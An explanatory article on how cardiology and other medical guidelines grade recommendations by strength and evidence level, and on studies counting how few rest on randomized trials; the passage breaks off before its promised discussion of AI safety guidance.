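# How much of clinical guidance rests on expert opinion rather than trials, and what that means for AI safety guidance

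## How a guideline recommendation is made and graded

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which a medical society or public body tells clinicians what to do in specific situations, for example which patients should get a drug, when to order a scan, or whom to send for surgery. It consists of recommendations, each a single statement with its own grade. A guideline can contain hundreds of recommendations; the 2004 American guideline on STEMI, a severe kind of heart attack, had 422.

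The grade has two labels, one for how strongly the panel urges the action and one for the kind of evidence behind it. Because panels print the evidence label beside each recommendation, anyone can count how many rest on good trials and how many on the panel's judgment. Cardiologists have labelled their recommendations this way since 1998. *Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Tricoci, Allen and colleagues, 2009) counted the labels in American cardiology guidelines and found the top evidence label on only about one recommendation in ten. The question of how much rests on expert judgment also applies to AI safety guidance, meaning published recommendations to AI developers or governments on reducing harm from AI systems.

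The labels depend on which of two ways a treatment was studied. In a randomized controlled trial (RCT), researchers assign people to treatments by chance. In an observational study, they compare people whose treatment they did not assign, often using a registry, a running database of patients in ordinary care. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance and by treatment, so a gap in deaths too wide for chance must come from the drug. In an observational study, doctors may have given the drug to patients who were fitter to begin with, so the comparison mixes the drug's effect with the effect of better health, a problem called confounding.

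### From a question to a vote

The American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) have written guidelines together since the 1980s, and they publish their procedures. *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. It appeared in May and revised *2025 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2025), published seven months earlier.

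One of the manual's examples comes from the 2022 heart failure guideline. The panel recommended SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs doctors first used to treat diabetes, for patients with symptoms of chronic heart failure whose main pumping chamber ejects 40% or less of its blood with each beat ("reduced ejection fraction"). The aim is to reduce hospital stays for heart failure and deaths from cardiovascular disease, whether or not the patient has type 2 diabetes. The recommendation has the highest grade on both scales, class I and level A. The panel worked before the current manual existed, but the current rules show the steps such a recommendation has to pass.

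A standing Joint Committee of 16 members oversees about 20 guideline topics and checks each at least twice a year for new trials. When it decides that a topic is due, it appoints a writing committee. The 2025 edition gives the ideal size as 18 to 22 people, including cardiologists, members from other disciplines and at least one patient or lay representative. The chair cannot have relevant ties to industry.

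The committee then frames its questions in a fixed form called PICO (population, intervention, comparator, outcome), adding timing and setting where they apply. In the heart failure case, the population is the patients just described, the intervention is an SGLT2 inhibitor, and the outcomes are hospital stays and cardiovascular deaths. The comparator is a placebo on top of the usual drugs, because researchers have historically tested each new class of heart failure drug that way (MacDonald, Virani and colleagues, 2023, *Heart Failure Management in 2023*).

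One member, the section's primary author, searches the literature with help from a medical librarian. This person, too, must have no industry ties relevant to the section. He or she enters the pivotal studies in an evidence table, which the societies publish with the guideline, and drafts the recommendation with at most 200 words of supporting text. Only some questions get a formal systematic review, in which a separate committee screens all the research under a set protocol. The societies reserve these reviews for questions that affect many patients, have a large impact on care or have produced conflicting data, and generally consider them unnecessary where the evidence is clear.

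After a first round of outside review, the whole committee meets for a few days to go through every recommendation, revise the wording and take an informal vote. The formal vote comes later and is anonymous. Members with relevant industry ties sit out, and the rest vote to accept or reject. Under the 2025 edition, a recommendation passed with more than 51% of the votes; Otto and colleagues raised the threshold to more than 75%. If a recommendation falls short, the committee can vote up to twice more. If it fails the third vote, it is removed from the guideline along with its supporting text and its rows in the evidence table. The societies publish no minority report, so readers don't see the proposals that split the panel.

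Reviewers whose names the writers do not know then carry out a second outside review. They are asked, among other things, whether each class is appropriate and each level well supported. If their comments lead the panel to change either label, it has to vote again. The level is therefore partly a matter of judgment, because somebody proposes it after reading the studies and colleagues agree or object. Tricoci and colleagues called it a combination of an objective description of the studies and expert consensus.

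### Class: how strongly the panel urges the action

The class of recommendation reflects the balance of benefit against risk. The classes are 1, 2a, 2b and 3 in the current manual, but older guidelines and most of the literature use Roman numerals.

- Class I is strong: do this, because the benefit far outweighs the risk.
- Class IIa is moderate: the benefit clearly outweighs the risk, by a smaller margin.
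- Class IIb is weak: the benefit equals the risk or slightly exceeds it.
- Class III is a recommendation against. The societies now divide it into "no benefit", where benefit and risk are equal, and "harm", where the risk is greater.

These definitions have changed. In the guidelines that Tricoci and colleagues studied, class I meant "evidence and/or general agreement" that a treatment was useful and effective. Class II, which has been split into IIa and IIb since 1990, meant that the evidence conflicted or that opinions diverged. The class used to depend on how far experts agreed, and now depends on how much benefit they expect from the treatment. If a panel agreed unanimously that a drug helps a little, its recommendation would look like class I under the old wording but closer to IIb under the new one. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC), which publishes its own guidelines using a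 modified version of the American scheme, still had the agreement-based wording when MacDonald and colleagues compared the systems in 2023.

### Level: what kind of evidence stands behind it

The level of evidence began in 1998 with three letters. Since about 2015 the ACC and AHA have split B and C in two, which makes five grades. The ESC has kept three. (A meta-analysis, which all the versions mention, is a study that pools the results of several others.)

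| Level | ACC/AHA, older wording | ACC/AHA, current wording | ESC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several randomized trials, or meta-analyses | High-quality evidence from more than one RCT; meta-analyses of high-quality RCTs; or one or more RCTs that high-quality registry studies corroborate | Several randomized trials, or meta-analyses |
| B | One randomized trial, or non-randomized studies | **B-R** (randomized): moderate-quality evidence from one or more RCTs, or meta-analyses of such trials. **B-NR** (non-randomized): moderate-quality evidence from well-designed, well-executed non-randomized studies, or meta-analyses of them | One randomized trial, or large non-randomized studies |
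| C | Expert opinion, case studies or standards of care | **C-LD** (limited data): studies, randomized or not, with limitations of design or execution; meta-analyses of these; studies of mechanism in humans. **C-EO** (expert opinion): consensus of experts from clinical experience | Consensus of experts and/or small studies, retrospective studies, registries |

The definition of level A has changed. Two randomized trials were enough under the older wording, which didn't mention their quality. Two middling trials that were once rated A should now get B-R, while a single trial supported by good registry data used to count as B and can now reach A. The manual doesn't allow a single trial to reach A by itself, however large, because any one trial may contain a systematic error. The shares of level A recommendations in 2008 and today are therefore based on slightly different definitions, and it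 is hard to tell from the definitions alone whether the change raised or lowered the share overall.

Level C is harder to interpret because it covers more than expert opinion. The older American definition also included case studies, and the European one includes small studies, retrospective studies (which look back through existing records) and registries. A count of European level C recommendations therefore gives an upper limit on the number that rest on opinion alone. The finer American scale has separate labels for recommendations based on clinical experience (C-EO), which need no reference, and those based on poor data (C-LD).

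Otto and colleagues' examples give some idea of how poor the evidence can be. For B-NR, they cite a registry report on 30,000 patients that compares two ways of managing a condition by statistically matching similar patients, and a similar analysis of 9,000 patients from an academic database. For C-LD, they cite one hospital's after-the-fact report on 139 procedures for heart rhythm problems in pregnant women, and a registry report on 231 patients taking a combination of two drugs, with no good statistical correction for how doctors had chosen the patients.

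A recommendation graded C-LD can still draw on trials. The manual's sample page shows a class I recommendation that people with high blood pressure who are at risk of heart failure should get their pressure below 130/80. Its level is C-LD, although the supporting text cites a large randomized trial in which tighter control led to less heart failure and fewer cardiovascular deaths. The manual does not explain why, but the supporting text suggests a reason. The researchers aimed for a systolic pressure (the upper number) below 120, measured under a research protocol, and readings in an ordinary clinic typically run 5 to 10 points higher. The panel converted the trial's target into one for ordinary clinics, and no trial in the supporting text tested the converted target.

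### Why a strong recommendation can have weak evidence

The manual treats class and level as independent, so a strong recommendation can rest on limited evidence. Another of its examples concerns patients who may have a moderately or severely narrowed heart valve, are about to have an operation, and have had no heart ultrasound in the past year. They should have one if their condition has changed since the last examination, a recommendation graded class I, level C-LD. An ultrasound is painless and carries almost no risk, while a patient can die if the surgical team does not know about a badly narrowed valve, so the benefit may far outweigh the risk even without a randomized trial.

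Such pairings are common. Of the 1,305 class I recommendations in the guidelines that Tricoci and colleagues examined for evidence levels, 481 were level C and 245 were level A. The opposite mismatch also occurs, as 69 of the 314 level A recommendations in those guidelines were in class II or III. Good trials can show that a treatment does nothing, or that its benefit is so small that the side effects nearly cancel it.

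Class and level are largely independent, but a panel must generally have evidence above level C to tell clinicians that a treatment does harm. Choosing a class also always involves what Tricoci and colleagues describe as a value judgment about how much the various benefits and risks matter. No study can supply that judgment, so two panels can read the same trials, agree on the level and still choose different classes.

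### GRADE

Many guideline panels outside the ACC and AHA, including those of the Canadian Cardiovascular Society, use a different system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations). It also has separate ratings for the strength of a recommendation and the evidence behind it. But panels using GRADE rate evidence by how certain they can be about the size of an effect, while the ACC/AHA levels start from the type and number of studies.

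Certainty has four levels. High certainty means further research is very unlikely to change the panel's confidence in the estimate. Moderate certainty means further research is likely to have an important effect on that confidence and may change the estimate. Low certainty means further research will probably change the estimate, and very low certainty means any estimate is very uncertain.

Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel then moves it. Five things bring the rating down:

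- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies;
- inconsistency, where studies disagree with no good explanation;
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question;
- imprecision, where too few patients or events leave the effect blurred;
- publication bias, where unfavourable results probably never reached print.

A panel can also raise its rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if it appeared despite likely confounding that would have hidden it. A panel grading the 130/80 blood pressure target this way could start at high because of the trial and then mark the evidence down for indirectness, but it would have to report the downgrade. MacDonald and colleagues prefer GRADE to the traditional American levels because they find it more transparent and open to finer interpretation.

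The recommendation is then strong or weak, for or against the intervention. Its strength depends on the certainty of the evidence, the gap between desirable and undesirable effects, patients' values and preferences, and cost.

MacDonald and colleagues call the systems conceptually similar, but the levels match only loosely in places that matter for counting. They place B-NR opposite GRADE's "moderate". A well-run registry study can earn B-NR as it stands, but under GRADE it starts at "low" and moves up only for a specific reason. The match is worse for expert opinion, or C-EO, which they place opposite "very low" even though GRADE does not treat expert opinion as a category of evidence. Under GRADE, experts interpret evidence. If all they have is what they have seen in their own patients, those observations are the evidence, and the panel should rate them, usually as very low. A "very low"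 recommendation in a GRADE guideline may therefore rest on a handful of bad trials or on one clinician's memory, and the label does not distinguish them.

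## Counts of evidence levels in cardiology guidelines

Reviewers count evidence levels by recording the class and level printed beside each recommendation in a guideline. For the 2009 study, ACC staff did this for every ACC/AHA guideline from 1984 to September 2008, and Tricoci and colleagues then analysed the levels in the editions still in force. They left out focused updates, which revise a few recommendations after new trials appear, because these don't cover a whole topic.

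The reviewers count the evidence levels that panels assigned, without rereading the trials. If a panel gave a treatment level A based on two weak trials, the reviewers still count that recommendation as level A. Two people who count the same guideline should therefore get the same total. The counts are a good record of what panels printed, but a less certain guide to the evidence itself, because a panel can be too generous or too strict with its labels.

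Three later studies used the same method on other sets of guidelines. *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019) repeated the American count ten years later and added the ESC guidelines. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) covered both American and European guidelines from January 2013 to September 2024, including editions that newer ones had already replaced, and also scored how carefully the panels had worked. *Coevolutionary analysis of evidence and recommendations in STEMI clinical practice guidelines* (Borges do Nascimento, Lopes and colleagues, *American Heart Journal*, April 2026) counted only recommendations on treating STEMI in hospital, across 26 guidelines from 1990 to 2023.

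| Count | Guidelines | Recommendations | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricoci and colleagues | 16 ACC/AHA, in force in 2008 | 2,711 | 314 (11.6%) | 1,089 (40.2%) | 1,246 (46.0%) |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, American | 26 ACC/AHA, in force in early 2019 | 2,930 | 248 (8.5%) | 1,465 (50.0%) | 1,217 (41.5%) |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, European | 25 ESC, in force in early 2019 | 3,399 | 484 (14.2%) | 1,053 (31.0%) | 1,862 (54.8%) |
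| Gomes and colleagues | 47 ESC and 29 ACC/AHA, 2013–2024 | 10,923 | 1,535 (14.1%) | 4,365 (40.0%) | 5,023 (46.0%) |
| Borges do Nascimento and colleagues | 26 from both bodies, STEMI treatment only | 1,633 with a level | 367 (22.5%) | 638 (39.1%) | 628 (38.5%) |

Across cardiology, about 8% to 14% of recommendations have the top evidence label. The share for STEMI is higher, as expected for a common, deadly condition studied in many trials, but still under a quarter.

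The four studies are not independent. Two of the 2009 authors also worked on the 2019 study, two of the 2019 authors worked on the STEMI study, and many guidelines appear in more than one count. The studies' agreement confirms that the evidence levels were copied accurately, but it adds less than agreement among four independent studies would.

The STEMI row excludes 506 of the published paper's 2,139 recommendations because they have no level of evidence, and including them would count them as if they had fallen short of level A. They all come from guidelines published between 1990 and 2000, when panels rarely or never printed levels. Excluding them raises the level A share from 17.2% (367 of 2,139, from the paper's main table) to 22.5% (367 of 1,633). The paper's abstract puts the share at 17.7% and its discussion at 17.1%.

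### What levels B and C contain

Fanaroff and colleagues describe level C as "expert opinion only", and Gomes and colleagues say that 46% of the recommendations they counted rested solely on expert opinion. But level C also includes small or weak studies, so 41.5%, 54.8% and 46% are upper limits on the share that rests on opinion alone. The newer American labels separate expert opinion from these studies, but the counts combine them.

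Level B is mixed too. In the eight ACC/AHA guidelines that split level B by study type, Fanaroff and colleagues found 543 level B recommendations, of which 144 (26.5%) rested on randomized trials and 399 on observational studies. If that ratio held for all 26 American guidelines, about 390 of their 1,465 level B recommendations would have a randomized trial behind them. Adding the 248 level A recommendations would bring the share with randomized evidence of moderate quality or better to roughly 22% of all recommendations, compared with about 8% that meet the level A standard. The 22% is a rough estimate, since the eight newer guidelines may not be typical.

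### Pooled and median shares

People who cite the 2009 study give its level A share as 11%, 11.5% or 12%. Fanaroff and colleagues use all three in one paper. The differences come from two ways of averaging and from rounding.

The pooled share combines the recommendations from all the guidelines, and 314 out of 2,711 is 11.58%, which rounds to 12%. The figure of 11.5% is probably the same number truncated. Longer guidelines count for more in a pooled share. The STEMI guideline, with 422 recommendations, has almost nine times the weight of the guideline on preventing a second heart attack or stroke, which has 48.

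For the median share, the authors first work out a percentage for each guideline and then take the middle one, so every guideline counts once whatever its length. Here are the 16 guidelines in order of their level A share, using the counts that Tricoci and colleagues published:

| ACC/AHA guideline | Recommendations | Level A | Level A share | Level C share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise testing, 2002 | 71 | 0 | 0% | 8.5% |
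| Valvular heart disease, 2008 | 320 | 1 | 0.3% | 70.6% |
| Radionuclide imaging (scans with a radioactive tracer), 2003 | 84 | 4 | 4.8% | 26.2% |
| Pacemakers and similar devices, 2008 | 122 | 6 | 4.9% | 58.2% |
| Fast rhythms from the upper heart, 2003 | 147 | 9 | 6.1% | 56.5% |
| Stable angina (chest pain on exertion), 2002 | 235 | 15 | 6.4% | 54.5% |
| Dangerous rhythms from the lower heart, 2006 | 217 | 21 | 9.7% | 58.5% |
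| Opening arteries with a balloon or stent, 2005 | 136 | 15 | 11.0% | 47.8% |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), 2006 | 111 | 13 | 11.7% | 58.6% |
| Heart checks before other surgery, 2007 | 50 | 6 | 12.0% | 32.0% |
| STEMI, 2004 | 422 | 57 | 13.5% | 47.2% |
| Peripheral artery disease, 2005 | 237 | 36 | 15.2% | 24.9% |
| Coronary bypass surgery, 2004 | 84 | 16 | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| Secondary prevention, 2006 | 48 | 11 | 22.9% | 8.3% |
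| Unstable angina, 2007 | 298 | 70 | 23.5% | 29.5% |
| Heart failure, 2005 | 129 | 34 | 26.4% | 54.3% |

The median across the 16 guidelines is 11.4%, the midpoint of the eighth and ninth values (11.0% and 11.7%). The abstract gives it as 11% right after the pooled counts ("314 recommendations of 2711 total ... (median, 11%)"), so readers can easily mistake it for the pooled percentage.

The exercise testing guideline gives a level of evidence for only nine of its 71 recommendations, but the pooled total of 2,711 includes all 71. Excluding the 62 without a level would raise the pooled share slightly, to 11.9%.

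The pooled share of level A recommendations and the median share per guideline are nearly the same for the American guidelines, but they differ considerably for the European (ESC) ones. In the 2019 study, the pooled ESC share was 14.2% and the median was 9.1%. A quarter of ESC guidelines have shares above 23.1%, which raises the pooled figure but not the median. The pooled figure is the probability that a randomly chosen ESC recommendation has level A, while the median better describes the typical ESC guideline.

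### The spread between topics

The level A share varied widely around the average. The 2008 guideline on valvular heart disease had one level A recommendation out of 320, and 226 at level C. Heart failure had the highest level A share of the 16 guidelines, yet more than half of its recommendations were level C. Researchers had run many trials on some of the decisions heart failure specialists make and few or none on the rest.

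Ten years later, guidelines on heart valves still had one of the lowest level A shares. In the 2019 study, valvular and congenital heart disease (defects present from birth) had the lowest share in both systems, at 2.0% in the American guidelines and 2.5% in the European ones. General and preventive cardiology had the highest, at 14.5% and 25.0%. Gomes and colleagues list general cardiology among the areas with the lowest shares, but they counted prevention separately. The high figure in the 2019 study probably comes from the preventive guidelines, on subjects such as blood pressure and cholesterol.

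*Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines* found that only one of the 208 recommendations in the ESC's guideline on heart disease in pregnancy was level A. Another 21 were level B, and 186 (89.4%) were level C.

### Strong recommendations

To some extent, panels save their firmest wording, class I, for treatments with the best evidence. In 2008, 18.8% of class I recommendations were level A, against 11.6% of all recommendations. In the 2019 study, 180 of 1,272 class I recommendations (14.2%) in the American guidelines were level A, as were 349 of 1,622 (21.5%) in the European ones.

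The pattern is the same if we count class III recommendations, which advise against a treatment, together with class I. Fanaroff and colleagues found 1,604 recommendations in the two classes in the American guidelines, of which 12.9% were level A and 38.2% were level C. The European guidelines had 1,884, of which 21.3% were level A and 49.6% were level C. The ESC guidelines therefore have a larger share of strong recommendations backed by several trials, and also a larger share with little or no good evidence.

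### Change over time

Tricoci and colleagues compared the first editions of 12 ACC/AHA guidelines with the editions current in 2008 and found that the number of recommendations had risen 48% since the 1980s, from 1,330 to 1,973. The paper's breakdown by type of guideline doesn't add up to this increase, because one table lists the 2007 unstable angina guideline with 128 recommendations and another lists it with 298. The 48% depends on the larger number, which also matches that guideline's counts by level of evidence. With 128, the rise would be 36%.

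The number of class II recommendations, where the evidence conflicted or opinions diverged, grew fastest. Only six of the guidelines had an earlier edition with evidence levels. Their newer editions had a median of 6 more recommendations at level A, 13 more at level B and 24 more at level C. Panels were incorporating new trials, but they were adding recommendations without trials faster. Six guidelines is a small sample, and they were the ones the societies updated most often.

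The 2019 study had more pairs of editions to compare, 16 from each body:

| Median per guideline | ACC/AHA, previous edition | ACC/AHA, current edition | ESC, previous edition | ESC, current edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A share | 11.7% | 9.0% | 17.6% | 15.1% |
| Level B share | 41.9% | 51.0% | 33.4% | 31.7% |
| Level C share | 51.9% | 36.7% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| Level A share within class I | 20.7% | 16.1% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
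| Number of level A recommendations | 10.5 | 11.5 | 26 | 21 |

Fanaroff and colleagues conclude that the level A share had not meaningfully increased. They checked absolute numbers as well as shares because one successful trial can settle a question and raise several new ones, so the share can fall even as evidence accumulates. The absolute numbers hardly changed either. In 10 of the 16 American pairs, the older edition had more level A recommendations than the newer one.

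The 16 older American guidelines contained 3,154 recommendations in total and the newer editions 2,159, so longer documents cannot explain why the level A share failed to rise. The balance between levels B and C did change. The paper attributes this at least partly to large new databases and better statistical methods, which let researchers run observational studies on questions that panels had previously settled by opinion.

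The number of in-hospital treatment recommendations in the ACC/AHA STEMI guideline fell from 341 in 2004 to 113 in 2013, and the number at level A fell from 52 to 15. The level A share fell from 15.2% to 13.3%, and the level C share from 44.9% to 28.3%. In the ESC's STEMI guideline, the level A share barely changed, from 31.5% in 2017 to 32.3% in 2023.

Borges do Nascimento and colleagues also plot the levels year by year. The level A share was 15% in 2004 and 32% in 2023, but comparing each society with its own earlier guideline removes most of this rise, because the 2004 figure is American, the 2023 figure is European, and the ESC gives level A more often. The share also peaks in 1999 and 2021, but those years had only three and 16 labelled recommendations, respectively.

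Some counts show a higher share of level A recommendations in newer ESC guidelines. The share was 17.4% in guidelines issued in 2017 and 2018, against 12.8% in older guidelines still in force. A separate count of 50 ESC guidelines, which Physician's Weekly summarised, found that the share rose from 17% in the previous editions to 20% in the latest ones. That count included 6,972 recommendations, 16% of them at level A. In American guidelines, the share fell from 9.5% in older guidelines to 5.7% in those of 2017 and 2018.

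Part of the American drop probably comes from the subjects that came up for revision. Four of the six ACC/AHA guidelines from those two years dealt with fainting, slow heart rhythms, dangerous fast rhythms and congenital heart disease, where trials are scarce. The drop may also reflect a tighter definition of level A, which began to ask for high-quality trials at about the same time.

Gomes and colleagues found that the shares of class I and level A recommendations stayed roughly constant from 2013 to 2024. In the 2024 guidelines, 16.2% of recommendations were level A. Together, the counts show no large change since 2008, though a rise of a few percentage points at the ESC is possible.

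### Two societies reading the same trials

The 2019 study found 17 topics on which both the ESC and the ACC/AHA had a current guideline. On these topics, 13.3% of the ESC's recommendations were level A, compared with 7.5% of the ACC/AHA's, and the ESC had the higher share on 13 of the 17. The difference is unexpected, since cardiologists in Europe and America read the same journals.

Fanaroff and colleagues offer two explanations for the nearly twofold gap between the societies. The societies may interpret the data differently, or a panel may hesitate to give level A when the trials enrolled patients only in other parts of the world. The gap may also arise because the societies often published their guidelines on a topic in different years, and because the two panels did not write the same list of recommendations. The gap is larger than any change over time in the counts, so a level A share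 reflects the habits of the panel as well as the state of the research.

The STEMI study found a similar gap. It reported that 15.1% of the ACC/AHA's recommendations since 2001 were level A, compared with 32.8% of the ESC's. However, the three ESC percentages add up to 103%, and the underlying counts (278 at level A, 293 at B and 319 at C) give 31.2%. The counts for the two societies also add up to 45 more recommendations than the paper's main table has for the same levels. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but errors of this size could not produce a twofold difference.

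The gap nearly disappears in advice on when to order a CT scan of the heart. *Comparison of cardiac computed tomography recommendations in recent ESC vs. ACC/AHA guidelines* found that two of 40 ESC recommendations and two of 54 ACC/AHA recommendations were level A.

The ESC has a larger share of level A recommendations than the ACC/AHA, but it also has more at level C, so its guidelines don't necessarily rest on better evidence overall. Gomes and colleagues counted 3,762 ESC recommendations at level C (50.8%). For the ACC/AHA, they counted 2,260 at levels A and B and 1,261 at level C. They report these as 65.1% and 34.9%, but the counts give 64.2% and 35.8%. The counts seem to be right, since the two level C figures add up to the overall level C total of 5,023 and the ESC percentage matches its count. The error is too small to affect the comparison.

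### Scores for rigour

Gomes and colleagues also assessed how the panels had found and weighed their evidence. They used AGREE II, a checklist that an international group of researchers and guideline developers created to judge guidelines. Its section on rigour has eight items, each worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 56. Two reviewers scored every guideline separately and then resolved their disagreements.

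The average was 29. ACC/AHA guidelines averaged 36 and ESC guidelines 24, and most of the gap came from three items:

| Item (maximum 7) | ESC | ACC/AHA |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic search for evidence | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Stated criteria for selecting evidence | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Strengths and limits of the evidence described | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Risks weighed against benefits | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Recommendations linked to their evidence | 6.0 | 6.8 |
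| Outside review | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Procedure for updating | 1.0 | 2.7 |

The ESC guidelines scored close to 1, the lowest possible score, for their literature searches. Of the 47 ESC guidelines, 45 did not declare a systematic search, whereas 27 of the 29 ACC/AHA guidelines declared and described one. Nine guidelines, all American, had full systematic reviews commissioned for some of their questions. Among the European guidelines, the 2022 one on pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs), which the ESC wrote with the European Respiratory Society, scored highest on this item.

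These scores bear on the evidence levels. A panel that hasn't searched systematically can overlook a trial, or cite the trials that favour a treatment and miss those that don't, and readers can't tell from the label that this has happened. Labels may also be too low. The ESC's 2024 guideline on atrial fibrillation recommends a particular score for estimating a patient's risk of stroke and labels the recommendation C, but Gomes and colleagues think an existing analysis of a nationwide patient database could have justified B or higher.

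The checklist measures what a guideline documents, which may be less than what the panel did. Both societies scored 2 out of 7 for outside review, although the current ACC/AHA manual requires two rounds of it. The authors accept that a low score does not make a guideline useless in practice, and that the checklist doesn't assess whether the recommendations are clinically right. Scores for both societies have been fairly flat. The American scores rose until 2018, fell and then levelled off, and the ESC's improved somewhat in 2024, when it began publishing detailed evidence tables.

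### What the counts can miss

Fanaroff and colleagues call the share of recommendations at level A a surrogate for the evidence in cardiology, and they name several ways it could mislead. Some level B recommendations may rest on a good randomized trial that doesn't quite meet the standard for level A. A new treatment can make an older, well-tested one obsolete, and the guideline loses a level A recommendation when the panel drops the old treatment. Leaving out focused updates may also lower the share, since societies usually write these when new trial results come out.

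Recommendations sometimes disappear without explanation. Borges do Nascimento and colleagues found that advice for STEMI on nitrates, drugs that widen blood vessels, was missing from the ACC/AHA guidelines after 2004, and advice on morphine and similar painkillers after 2008. The panels had neither downgraded these recommendations nor moved them to class III. A change in the share of level A recommendations between editions therefore reflects both new evidence and editorial decisions about what to keep. Borges do Nascimento and colleagues also note that, because no independent group reviewed the evidence labels, their count includes any misjudgments by the original panels, a problem they call "carried-out bias".

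The level A share also depends on how much a society tries to cover. The ACC and AHA aim to advise on a broad set of decisions for each disease, including those that no trial has addressed. The US Preventive Services Task Force, as Tricoci and colleagues point out, avoids making recommendations without supporting evidence. If the ACC and AHA followed that policy by deleting every level C recommendation, their 2008 level A share would rise from 11.6% to about 22% without any new evidence.

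Future European counts will again not be directly comparable with earlier ones. *2024 Revision of the level of evidence grading system* (2025) redefines the ESC's level C to include a single small randomized trial and non-randomized studies that do not control carefully for bias. Some of these studies would have been level B under the old wording, so the share of level C could rise in future ESC guidelines even if the underlying research does not change.

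## Other specialties and other ways of counting

The top evidence label appears on between 7% and 30% of recommendations in counts from cancer, infectious disease, gastroenterology and emergency medicine, compared with 8% to 14% in cardiology. The lowest and highest figures both come from cancer. The label is therefore not generally rarer in these fields, even though cardiologists run more large trials than most specialists.

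### Cancer

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) gives its recommendations a level of evidence from I to V. Skelin, Perkov-Stipičin and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of evidence and grades of recommendation*, extracted 1,823 recommendations from the ESMO guidelines on 41 topics that were current in December 2022. Of these, 550 (30%) were at level I, and the median share per guideline was 26%. Another 49% of all recommendations were at levels III to V, which range from cohort studies (observational studies that follow a group over time) to expert opinion.

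One large, well-run randomized trial can be enough for level I, as can a meta-analysis of good trials whose results agree. The mix of subjects also raises the level I share. Just over half of the recommendations (942) concerned drugs, and 42% of those were level I, compared with 16% for surgery and for diagnosis and 10% for follow-up. Skelin and colleagues suggest that drug recommendations reach level I more often because regulators insist on trials and manufacturers pay for them. When a recommendation had two levels, the reviewers recorded the more favourable one, which raises the level I share a little.

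The paper describes a decline in the share of recommendations at level I, from 37% in the first editions to 32% in the previous ones and 30% in the current ones. But the first editions cover 11 cancer topics, the previous ones 30 and the current ones 41. The 11 topics with no previous edition include rare cancers such as thymic tumours, penile cancer and hairy cell leukaemia, and contribute only 31 of roughly 340 level I recommendations. Without them, the current share is about 35%, slightly higher than the 32% in the previous editions on the same 30 topics. On the 11 topics with all three editions, the share fell from 37% to about 33%, then rose to about 43%. These like-for-like figures are approximate because the paper gives counts and rounded percentages for each cancer but no totals. They suggest that the apparent decline comes from ESMO extending its guidelines to cancers with fewer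 trials.

The level I share changed much more in individual topics. Between the previous and current editions, it rose from 21% to 53% in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and fell from 67% to 40% in metastatic colorectal cancer.

In the United States, the standard cancer guidelines come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). Their top label, category 1, typically requires several randomized trials or a meta-analysis. Skelin and colleagues put its share at 7%, but the paper they cite for that figure is an unrelated one on stroke prevention. The figure probably comes from one of the two NCCN counts they cite elsewhere, by Poonacha and Go (2011) and by Desai, Go and Poonacha (2021). If that figure is roughly right, it is less than a quarter of ESMO's share, and NCCN's stricter definition probably explains much of the gap.

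### Infectious disease, gastroenterology and emergency medicine

Lee and Vielemeyer (2011) counted 4,218 recommendations in 41 guidelines that the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) issued between 1994 and 2010. MDedge's *Evidence for Infectious Disease Guidelines Often Is Weak* reports that 14% were level I and more than half were level III, the lowest. ESMO's scale derives from IDSA's, but the older IDSA version has only three levels and a less strict top level. *The use of mannan antigen and anti-mannan antibodies*, a European panel's paper on diagnosing a fungal infection, uses the IDSA scale and prints its wording. Level I needs "at least one properly randomised, controlled trial", of any size. Level III covers the opinions of respected authorities, clinical experience, descriptive studies and reports of expert committees. The count therefore can't separate opinion from weak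 data. Nagavci, Schwingshackl and colleagues (2024) later studied the use of opinion directly in *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines*.

*Levels of Evidence Supporting Recommendations in Gastroenterology* (Saito, Yu and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,609 statements that American societies published between 2009 and 2023. According to the abstract, 13% of these statements had a high level of evidence, but that figure is 327 of the 2,609 that panels rated with GRADE. Most of the rest were "guidance" with no formal rating. Dividing by all 3,609 gives about 9%. The paper puts the other GRADE ratings at 37% moderate, 33% low and 24% very low, which with the 13% add up to 107%. Its separate figures for strong and conditional recommendations imply that the moderate share is nearer 31%.

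*Systematic review of emergency medicine clinical practice guidelines* (Venkatesh, Savage and colleagues, 2017) found 13 level A recommendations in the 19 current Clinical Policies, the guidelines of the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP). That is 9.2% of the 141 current recommendations reported in the abstract, or 10.7% of the 122 reported in a table. The 122 is probably right, since it fits the paper's overall total of 421 for current and past policies. On the table's figures, 48% of current recommendations were level C.

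| Guidelines | What the top level requires | Recommendations | Share at the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMO, cancer | One large, good randomized trial, or a meta-analysis of good trials that agree | 1,823 | 30% |
| NCCN, cancer | Typically several randomized trials, or a meta-analysis | not given | 7% |
| IDSA, infectious disease | One properly randomized trial | 4,218 | 14% |
| American gastroenterology societies | High certainty under GRADE | 2,609 | 13% |
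| ACEP, emergency medicine | For treatment, randomized trials; for diagnosis, prospective cohort studies; for either, overwhelming evidence of the next class down | 122 | 11% |

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

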